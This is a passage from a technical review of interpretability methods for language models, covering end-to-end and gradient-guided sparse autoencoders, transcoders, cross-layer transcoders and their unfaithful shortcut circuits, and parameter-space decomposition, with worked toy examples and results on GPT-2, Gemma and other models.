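Both end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active latents than the local SAE for the same increase in GPT-2's loss. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, they increased the loss less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training text didn't noticeably improve it.

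The end-to-end SAEs owe some of this advantage to training on almost the same quantity that the researchers measured. Still, the result shows that the local SAE used many of its active latents for details that GPT-2 barely needs for its predictions. The count of live latents (those that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens) is weaker evidence, because Braun and colleagues could lower it for every type of SAE by raising the learning rate, without much worsening the trade-off between L0 and prediction loss.

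They also found a real counterpart to the unused curve. At layer 10, GPT-2's activations vary a lot along one direction, which mainly marks the first token of a text. The SAE with the downstream term reproduced this component accurately at the first token but poorly elsewhere, where the correlation between original and reconstruction was only 0.26. Replacing the component at the later positions with values from other texts gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest of the 30 leading directions they tested. The local SAE reproduced the component accurately. A cluster of 593 of its latents pointed partly away from this direction, compared with two latents in the other SAE. The cluster was clearly shaped by something the model hardly uses, but it made up less than 2% of the local SAE's 33,000 live latents.

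Other differences between the dictionaries were harder to judge. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the SAE with the downstream term had broader ones. But the SAE with the downstream term had 48 latents in a cluster mostly for new lines and the marker between documents, where the local SAE had two. The two kinds of SAE had about equal automated interpretability scores at similar L0, but at similar prediction loss, the SAE with the downstream term scored higher in two of the three layers tested.

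### The right output by a different route

Many activations can lead to the same output. Suppose two later units each copy one number from the activation, and the output is the sum of the two units. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, but through different units. An SAE that rebuilds (1, 0) as (0, 1) has a KL divergence of zero, but its latents describe a computation that the model didn't perform.

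If many dictionaries give the right output, we can't identify the one that matches the model from the output alone. Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem in the SAEs they trained only on KL divergence and sparsity. With these SAEs, the model's later activations were much further from the originals than with a local SAE, even though the predictions were about equally good. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different dictionaries.

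These SAEs also produced reconstructions that were too short. At layer 6, excluding the first token, they averaged 31% of the original activations' length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so shrinking the reconstruction lowers the L1 penalty with little increase in KL divergence. However, shrinking it also makes what later layers add too large relative to the existing activation. Correcting for length considerably reduced the errors at later layers, but the SAEs trained only on the output remained the worst of the three.

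The downstream term penalizes these different paths through the later layers. In the two-unit example, the units' values change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives a squared error of 2. On GPT-2, adding this term brought the errors in later layers close to those of the local SAE and made dictionaries trained with different seeds similar to each other.

However, this term again makes the SAE reproduce activations, whether or not the model uses them. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running total, so an unused pattern at layer 6 can still be present at layer 7 and count towards the SAE's loss there. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage latents that matter less to the output. Their example of a dropped direction came from layer 10, where they gave the term only a fiftieth of the weight it had at layer 6. At layer 6, an SAE with the term increased GPT-2's loss by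 0.124 at an L0 of 36.8, while one without it increased the loss by 0.099 at an L0 of 39.7. Part of that gap comes from the difference in L0.

Both end-to-end methods train more slowly than a local SAE, because every training step runs the rest of the model and passes gradients back through it. Training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long. At layer 6, training time rose from 4 hours 45 minutes to about 11 hours 20 minutes.

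### Whether the new directions affect the output more

If end-to-end training finds directions that matter more to the model, moving an activation along one of them should change the output more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using the SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained. At layer 6, they moved activations along the direction of a latent that wasn't active in the text and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions.

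Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the directions from pure end-to-end training had the least effect. For small pushes, directions from the local SAE had more effect than directions from the SAE with the downstream term, but the difference narrowed for larger pushes. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the pure end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through activation space, including parts that real activations rarely occupy.

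This counts against a simple reading of the end-to-end results, but it doesn't show that local latents are closer to the model's features. Moving an activation along the direction of an inactive latent may produce an activation that never occurs in the model. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 may also be unfair, as Lee and Heimersheim note, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

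Lee and Heimersheim also found that directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect, for all three training methods. But a direction can have a large effect without being a true feature, so this doesn't establish that very sparse dictionaries are better. They made comparison directions by subtracting one random vector from another, after matching the vectors' overall spread to that of real activations, and some SAE directions had less effect than these. A latent that mixes several common features could also have a large effect without matching any one of them.

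### Colour and shape again

The end-to-end losses still include a sparsity penalty, so they can still favor composed latents like those in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Take the blue and red squares and circles from earlier, with perpendicular directions of length 1 for each colour and shape. Suppose that later layers read colour and shape separately and that both affect the output. The two dictionaries then compare as follows:

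| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Downstream error | L0 | L1 penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

All three losses favor whole objects. The later layers receive the same activation from both dictionaries, so they compute the same output with either one. Any loss that depends only on the reconstruction and the sparsity of the code has this problem, however it measures the effect on the model. The problem also arises with absorption, since an "elephant" latent that includes "animal" can produce the same activation as two separate latents.

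Matching the output helps if the later layers ignore shape completely. The SAE can then leave out shape, because latents for "blue" and "red" preserve the output by themselves, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of 1.

End-to-end training can remove directions that the model doesn't use, but the dictionary may still encode relationships in the data that the model doesn't use. In the circle example, suppose the network outputs x and y separately instead of 2x + y. It then needs both numbers but doesn't use the fact that they lie on a circle. Latents for the two axes need two active at most points, while latents for arcs need only one. With enough arcs, the output error can be made as small as we like, so a strong preference for sparsity favors the arcs again.

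Testing the model's output on a combination missing from the SAE's training data could distinguish separate colour and shape latents from latents for whole objects. Suppose the SAE has seen red squares, blue squares and blue circles, but no red circles, and has learned one latent for each object it has seen. With non-negative latents and no offset, its closest reconstruction of a red circle contains red, blue, square and circle at half strength each, which doesn't clearly indicate either the colour or the shape. Separate latents could reconstruct the red circle exactly if the encoder had learned to read each property independently. The comparison would then favour separate latents, but the researcher would have to know which combinations to leave out, and ordinary end-to-end training includes no such test.

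### A short final stage of training

Most of the improvement in predictions may not require training on the output from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error and used the output only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage was

½(‖a − â‖² + α·KL)

with α adjusted for every batch so that the two terms were equal. This kept the total at about its previous size, so existing settings for the sparsity penalty still worked.

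The final stage closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE and its original loss. On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared training with this final stage to training on both terms throughout, using 500 million tokens for each. Training with the final stage did as well or better at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, and took about half the time. It did worse at an L0 of 20, where it hadn't finished converging. At 160, even reconstruction training alone was about as good as full end-to-end training.

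These were TopK SAEs, while Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so shrinkage may explain some of the larger advantage they found for end-to-end training.

Karvonen also tried limiting the change in the SAE's weights to a rank-2 matrix. Such a change can move thousands of dictionary directions, but it moves them all within the same two-dimensional space, so it can't give each latent an independent new meaning. It still achieved more than half of the improvement from the full final stage. Small corrections applied after the SAE achieved about 60% of that improvement, but they helped very little when added to an SAE that had already gone through the final stage. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction share a simple source of error that several methods can correct. A better output is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found better features.

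*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the SAE fixed and makes small changes to the language model instead. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. The method may be useful for running a model with an SAE inside it, but the lower loss doesn't show whether the dictionary describes the original model more accurately.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. After the final stage, ReLU SAEs improved at sparse probing and at RAVEL, an editing test like the one with Tokyo and Paris, but got worse at removing spurious correlations. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs, and their RAVEL scores fell. SAEs with full end-to-end training had prediction losses similar to those of SAEs with the short final stage but scored notably worse on several tests, including RAVEL and absorption.

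One possible reason is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, so it can't shuffle activations from different texts. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference in a check on the short final stage, but Karvonen didn't repeat the check for full end-to-end training. End-to-end SAEs may also describe the model's computation more accurately in ways that don't raise their benchmark scores. The low absorption scores could have a simpler explanation, which is that the output loss doesn't discourage absorption.

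### Choosing latents by their influence

Olmo and colleagues kept reconstruction error as the loss but changed which latents a TopK SAE may use. Their gradient SAE ranks each latent by

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The product dᵢ · g estimates how quickly the loss changes along that direction. Suppose β is 100,000, as in their experiments, and two latents have values of 5 and 3. If the loss changes at a rate of 0.000005 along the direction of the first and 0.00004 along that of the second, their scores are 7.5 and 15. An ordinary TopK SAE would choose the latent with a value of 5, but the gradient SAE chooses the other one. Only the chosen latents learn from that input, so training gradually shifts the dictionary towards influential directions.

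On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the model's loss slightly less. At an L0 of 32, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Three human raters judged 384 latents without knowing which method had produced them. They found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

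The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the output tokens that its direction pointed towards most strongly, then added the direction to activations in unrelated texts. The probability of those tokens rose on average more than five times as much with gradient SAEs as with TopK ones. The strongest latents of the two types had similar effects, and the averages differed because fewer gradient latents had no effect. This is good evidence that gradient latents influence the output more directly. But a latent that matters only through a later computation might not point towards any particular token, and would then do badly on this test even if it matched a real feature.

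Using gradients also changes what the code represents, because the prediction loss depends on the token that actually comes next. The same activation can therefore produce different active latents depending on a word the model hasn't seen yet. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. Olmo and colleagues point out that models may be insensitive to small changes to an activation, in which case the gradient would be a poor guide to the effect of removing a latent entirely.

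Gradients can also help select latents from an SAE after training. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked latents by their value times the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that value. They used a published SAE for Gemma 2 9B and reading questions that the model had answered correctly. Switching off the ten highest-ranked latents reduced exact answers from 100% to 51%, while switching off the ten with the highest average activation reduced them only to 92%. The gradient ranking should be better at finding latents that affect the answer, since it uses the answer, but the size of the difference still shows that strong activation is a poor sign of functional importance.

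*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures KL divergence to check whether sparse features retain the information needed to produce the output, then switches off the features with the largest activations. Switching off the most active features can confirm that they matter, but it can miss less active features that have more influence.

### Preserving what a probe can read

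An SAE can also aim to keep properties readable without reference to the model's own output. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, fits one linear probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then penalizes differences between their predictions. "Decoder" in the title means such a probe, not the part of the SAE that rebuilds activations. For n activations stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the matrix

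K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any set of target values into the predictions of the best linear probe, where λ discourages large weights. Comparing this matrix for the originals and the reconstructions covers all possible targets at once.

SAEs with the same reconstruction error and L0 can distort different probes. Suppose one SAE reconstructs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5, the first SAE distorts a probe that picks out the first activation, with a squared error of 0.037, but leaves a probe for the second unchanged. The other SAE does the reverse, so which one is better depends on which property matters.

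Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with the new penalty applied to one SAE in each pair. The penalty reduced the average distortion of probes by 10.6–11.4% and slightly reduced reconstruction error. About two thirds of random targets became clearly easier to preserve, and roughly one in ten became harder. GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text also stayed slightly closer to the original, with 1–3% lower KL divergence.

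On the "Mary and John" task described earlier, however, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. Unlike a probe fitted to the reconstructions, the model's later layers can't adapt to the way an SAE changes the activations, so an SAE can preserve information for a new probe without keeping it in a form those layers can use. The penalty also didn't gather concepts into fewer latents. In one pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

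## Approximating a layer's computation with sparse units

All the SAEs discussed so far take in an activation and output an approximation of the same activation, even when their loss depends on the model's predictions. A transcoder takes the input to one part of the network and predicts that part's output. Its latents are supposed to describe steps in the computation, which introduces a new kind of error, where they produce the right output through steps the network doesn't use.

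### Transcoders

In each layer of a language model, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to approximate the MLP. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but its input x is the MLP's input, and its output ŷ is a prediction of the MLP's output. The loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the same as for an early SAE except for the target.

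Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. With SAEs, a researcher has to follow the effect through the MLP's neurons, whose response depends on the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so if attention is held fixed, the effect of one latent on a later one depends on a fixed weight. This weight measures how closely the direction the first latent writes lines up with the direction the second one reads.

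Transcoder latents are also easier to describe. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output in Pythia-160M, both with 32 active latents. The transcoder's latents had an average automated interpretability score of 78.7%, and the SAE's had 70.2%. But absorption was about equally common in both, as expected, since both reward sparsity in the same way.

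Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, argues that the choice of latents matters more when they approximate a computation than when they reconstruct an activation. An SAE with accurate, readable latents may describe an activation awkwardly, but it doesn't mislead about what the activation contains. A transcoder with equally readable latents and low error may compute the MLP's output by a different mechanism, and its output may then be wrong on new kinds of input. Olah calls a transcoder mechanistically faithful if its mechanism matches the original's. The difference between the mechanisms is limited because a transcoder covers a single layer and has to match the real output there. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program.

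### A latent for a point the layer never memorized

Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful even within one layer. The layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in an input is usually zero, and otherwise is a random value between −1 and 1. Olah trained transcoders with a tanh penalty, which levels off as a latent's value grows, so it approximates the number of active latents better than L1 does. On these inputs, the transcoder recovered the layer's neurons almost exactly.

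He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder grew a latent of the form

p · ReLU(w(p·x) − b)

With w = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has a value of 1 at p and outputs exactly p. The layer has no counterpart to this latent and processes p like any other input.

The memorizing latent lowers L0 because p would otherwise activate three latents, one for each nonzero number, and now activates only one. If p makes up a share r of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the memorizing latent lowers the average penalty by 2λr. When r is 5%, average L0 falls by 0.1. This fits Olah's experiments, in which he varied the repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty and found that memorization depended on their product.

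To use fewer active latents at p, the transcoder has to keep the three ordinary latents inactive there, and training did this by rotating them. For example, a latent that computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ is zero at p and still gives the correct 0.8 on (0.8, 0, 0, …). But it also fires at 0.25 on (0, −0.5, 0, …), where it should be zero. Memorizing p therefore makes the transcoder worse on some other inputs, so it helps overall only if p is common enough.

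Language models memorize some of their training text, and a transcoder should have latents for that text. But a latent for a memorized passage looks the same whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Comparing how outputs respond to small changes

At p, the original layer and the memorizing latent give the same output, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first number in the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's nonzero outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1, 1), while the memorizing latent's change to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

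The Jacobian is a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input. For the three numbers in question, the layer's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorizing latent's consists entirely of ones. Olah proposed penalizing the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This sums the squared differences between the entries. The sum is 6 in the example and at least 2 for any choice of w, but 0 for the faithful solution.

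Calculating whole Jacobians would take a great deal of compute, because each token's Jacobian has 5.3 million entries (2,304 inputs by 2,304 outputs). Olah instead multiplied both Jacobians by the same random vector v and penalized ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖². On average, this is the same as penalizing the difference between the full Jacobians, and it needs only ordinary gradient calculations.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent. The latents for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

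A transcoder might still match the Jacobian in an unintended way, by learning latents with large weights and very negative offsets. These latents are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty, but they contribute a lot to the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this. A perfect match may not be desirable if the model uses superposition. When a single feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help to represent, and the transcoder need not copy the weak ones. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

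Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the layer's. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out that each active latent adds a matrix of rank one to the transcoder's Jacobian, so its rank can't exceed the number of active latents. In an 18-layer model, they found that this match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew larger. At the same L0, units that each switch on a whole linear transformation, instead of writing a single direction, matched the layer's Jacobian better. They tried these units partly because transcoders have the same fault as the sparsest dictionary for the days of the week. Transcoders break addition into many separate facts, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, although the model may do the sum with a few geometric operations.

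### How much of a real MLP transcoders match

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in ordinary language models. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents that were copies of single neurons, meaning that their read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron. With only the other latents, the similarity was about 0.05.

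The limit on rank doesn't explain the low figure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons, using the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active latents, and the similarity in later layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

The latents that copied neurons were also the most reproducible. Two transcoders with about 32,000 latents, trained from different random starts, had 9,800 latents in common, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the number in common only to 22,000. That is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative values count separately.

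In a simpler comparison, the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output much worse. This suggests that transcoders devote some of their capacity to things the model doesn't use. End-to-end training had earlier produced a similar result for SAEs.

None of this proves that the remaining latents are spurious. Transcoder latents were far better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases such as "social security". The best latent for a phrase had that phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Jacobians also capture only the response to small changes. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such latents.

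### Latents that write to every later layer

With one transcoder per layer, the same concept often turns up in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. They introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge such chains. A latent in a CLT reads the activation at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the prediction for layer l is

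ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) z(k), summed over all layers k up to l

The CLT replaced the seven Copenhagen steps with latents in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which makes a circuit much easier to read. Replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a CLT of 10 million latents left the most likely next word unchanged on half of the test prompts.

The shorter graph can also leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and then the two kinds reinforced each other through several layers. The CLT's graph shows none of these steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the model does work that way. They also note that even zero error on the training data wouldn't guarantee that the CLT uses the same mechanism as the model, so they test their graphs by changing latents and checking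 the effects. One layer after such a change, the CLT's prediction had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the actual effect in the model, but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested a CLT on a network whose circuit they had written by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

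e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The same goes for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which reads the results of the first:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true.

A CLT can skip the second step. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) reads only the original inputs and fires on just one of their 16 possible combinations, where a and c are true and b and d are false. Three similar latents cover the other combinations that make the expression true. If all four write to the second layer's output, i is correct for every combination, and nothing has to read e, f, g or h.

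The trained CLT learned a solution of this kind. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with eight latents in the first layer, and no latent in the second layer fired. Four of the eight fired for the combinations that make the expression true and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four handled cases where an XOR was false. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

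The CLT's circuit therefore shows two layers that each work directly from the inputs. In the real network, the second layer depends on the first, and cutting the connection between them stops it from working.

An average input activated about two of the CLT's latents but only 1.25 of the network's own neurons, so the CLT wasn't sparser than the network it described. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers standardized the outputs before training. An inactive neuron therefore no longer had an output of zero, and the latents may have had to make up the difference. Still, the experiment mainly shows that a CLT *can* learn the shortcut. The argument that training favors the shortcut rests on how extra decoders affect the penalty.

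### Why an extra decoder costs so little

If the loss counts active latents, as in a TopK CLT, an extra decoder is free. A latent that is already active can write to ten more layers without changing L0. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does take the decoders into account, but only weakly. For latent i it is

λ · tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all the latent's decoder vectors end to end into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, dᵢ has length √n instead of n. The tanh then flattens the cost further, since it can never exceed 1. With c = 1, λ = 1 and a latent value of 1, the costs are:

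| Layers written to | One latent with several decoders | A separate latent for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 7.62 |

Writing to a second layer adds 0.13, while activating another latent there adds 0.76. This difference makes a CLT good at merging the seven Copenhagen steps, where several layers strengthen the same feature. The increase is just as small when a latent skips a real intermediate step.

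One suggested remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that n vectors of equal length count n times as much as one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers. This may be because the tanh caps each latent's penalty at 1 however the lengths are combined. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would at least rule out the longest jumps between layers.

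### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If early latents in a CLT produce outputs that later latents would otherwise produce, the CLT should have more active latents in its early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly on the same data, the number of active latents was similar across layers.

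A larger model shows a weaker version of this pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that could divide 360 active latents per token freely among 36 layers. Most of layers 10 to 22, which are the hardest to reconstruct, got 12 to 14 each. Layer 3 got 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute the surplus in the early layers to decoders that add little to the count of active latents. But on the whole, layers that were harder to reconstruct got more latents, and the latents did not concentrate in the first layer as they did in GPT-2.

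Lange and colleagues used several dozen prompts to trace which layers' latents contributed to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next word. The contributions built up steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Other differences in training weaken this evidence, since the two sets of transcoders came from different groups. Also, a CLT latent in layer 1 that writes to layer 20 counts as a layer 1 contribution even if the model does compute that feature early and keep it.

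They also looked closely at one prediction. The standard MIT software license includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma completes the phrase with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of latents produced this word, one for forms of "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also responded to such lists outside the license, firing on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained them and on none of 20 controls. Turning it down made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in a license the researchers had made up. The CLT had no matching latents. Its circuit ran almost directly from the words of the license to the answer, as if the model had memorized the text.

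The two circuits suggest different accounts of what Gemma does. The steering results support the per-layer account, because they show that something in the model responds to lists of verbs in general. But this particular CLT may just have missed a latent, and one example can't show how often that happens.

In a broader but preliminary analysis of two published cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

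### Whether the steps matter if the outputs agree

Some critics of the XOR example say they care about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and they asked for a case where it does. The four-latent shortcut described above predicts wrongly when a = 1.5, a value that never occurred in training, b = −1, and c = d = 1. The original network computes e = 1.5 and then i = 0.5, but the shortcut's latents are all inactive and give i = 0.

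Defenders of the stricter standard reply that two mechanisms can produce the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, one program might multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. To tell whether a model works out an answer or looks it up, a researcher needs to know which steps it takes.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because researchers usually change values inside the network as well as its inputs. If a researcher sets e to zero on an input where e and g were both 1, the original network's i drops from 1 to 0. The shortcut still gives 1, because it doesn't depend on e. Anyone who used the CLT's circuit to predict the effect of such an edit would be wrong, even though the circuit gives the correct output on all 16 inputs.

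### A language model with known neurons

Researchers have lacked a network whose true units they know, apart from small hand-built circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step allows only eight to be active on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. The neurons are also readable, in that descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

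The researchers trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, and a transcoder to predict the same output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, so the dictionary size and L0 were exactly right. For each true output vector, they found the latent with the closest direction and averaged the cosine similarities. They repeated the test with other settings:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
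|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active (the true number) | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Random directions would score about 0.24 on this measure, so the SAE recovered surprisingly little. The activations were exact sparse sums from a fixed dictionary, which is the assumption behind SAEs, and they came from a trained language model instead of a random generator. As in earlier experiments, allowing too few active latents hurt the results, but allowing too many did not. Even with the correct number, the SAE did not find the right dictionary.

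The theory from earlier sections helps explain this. For 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions, the coherence guarantee covers codes with eight active latents only if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, and those of a trained network almost certainly aren't. The SAE's encoder also has only a single step to infer which neurons produced the sum it receives. The transcoder receives the MLP's input, from which the model itself computes the active neurons in a single step. Korznikov and colleagues give a different explanation, that an SAE can learn directions that are merely convenient for reconstruction, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour.

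The test suits transcoders unusually well because the model's MLP is itself a TopK transcoder with 8,192 latents. A perfect solution therefore exists, but training did not find it. The average similarity between the directions read by the transcoder's latents and those read by the MLP's neurons was only 0.564. The transcoder kept its lead when its sparsity rule differed from the model's, but it always shared the MLP's basic design.

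Most language models aren't built this way. In another experiment in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse one, with an error of about 8%. A typical neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. A transcoder learns only from inputs and outputs, which are nearly the same for both MLPs, so it would probably learn similar latents from either. Those latents would resemble the sparse MLP's neurons. For the dense MLP, they would describe a sparse layer that computes almost the same function, but inputs and outputs alone can't show whether the dense layer works that way.

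## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A layer's weights, unlike a transcoder's latents, determine exactly how the layer turns inputs into outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes splitting a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts called mechanisms that each do one job.

Their method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. A component is another list of the same length, so it can include weights from several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons in several layers, a single component could hold all the weights involved. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

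### Three requirements

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the originals. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix measures the activation along one direction and writes the result along another, like a transcoder latent without a threshold. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

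The papers on this approach call the first requirement faithfulness. Here the word concerns only the sum of the weights, whereas a faithful transcoder is one that uses the same intermediate steps as the model.

Components can add up to the original weights without revealing anything about the network. Someone could train a hundred unrelated networks on different tasks, use them as components, and add a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The sum would match the original weights exactly, and each input would need only one component, but no component would describe the original network. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is wholly or partly removed. The hundred networks fail this test because leaving the last component on alongside the right one would change the output.

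The count and the simplicity requirement together approximate a description length. To describe what the network used on one input, a sender names each needed component and gives its contents:

bits = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the needed components

C is the number of components, and α is the number of bits allowed for each unit of rank. With 1,024 components and α = 5, two rank-one components take 30 bits on an input where both are needed, while a single component of rank two takes 20. If the network uses the two equally often but not always together, merging them saves bits only when they share more than half of their uses. The level of detail depends on α, which the researcher chooses. At α = 0, everything merges into one component, the whole network, and at a very high α, every component has rank one.

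### Finding the components with gradients

Neither rank nor the number of needed components has a useful slope for gradient descent, so APD trains on substitutes. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and use gradients to estimate how much removing each component would change the output.
2. Keep the components with the largest estimated effects, up to a fixed total for the batch, as BatchTopK does with latents.
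3. Run the network again on each input with only the kept components, and compare the output with the original.
4. Adjust the components to reduce this difference, the gap between their sum and the original weights, and a penalty that approximates the rank of the kept components.

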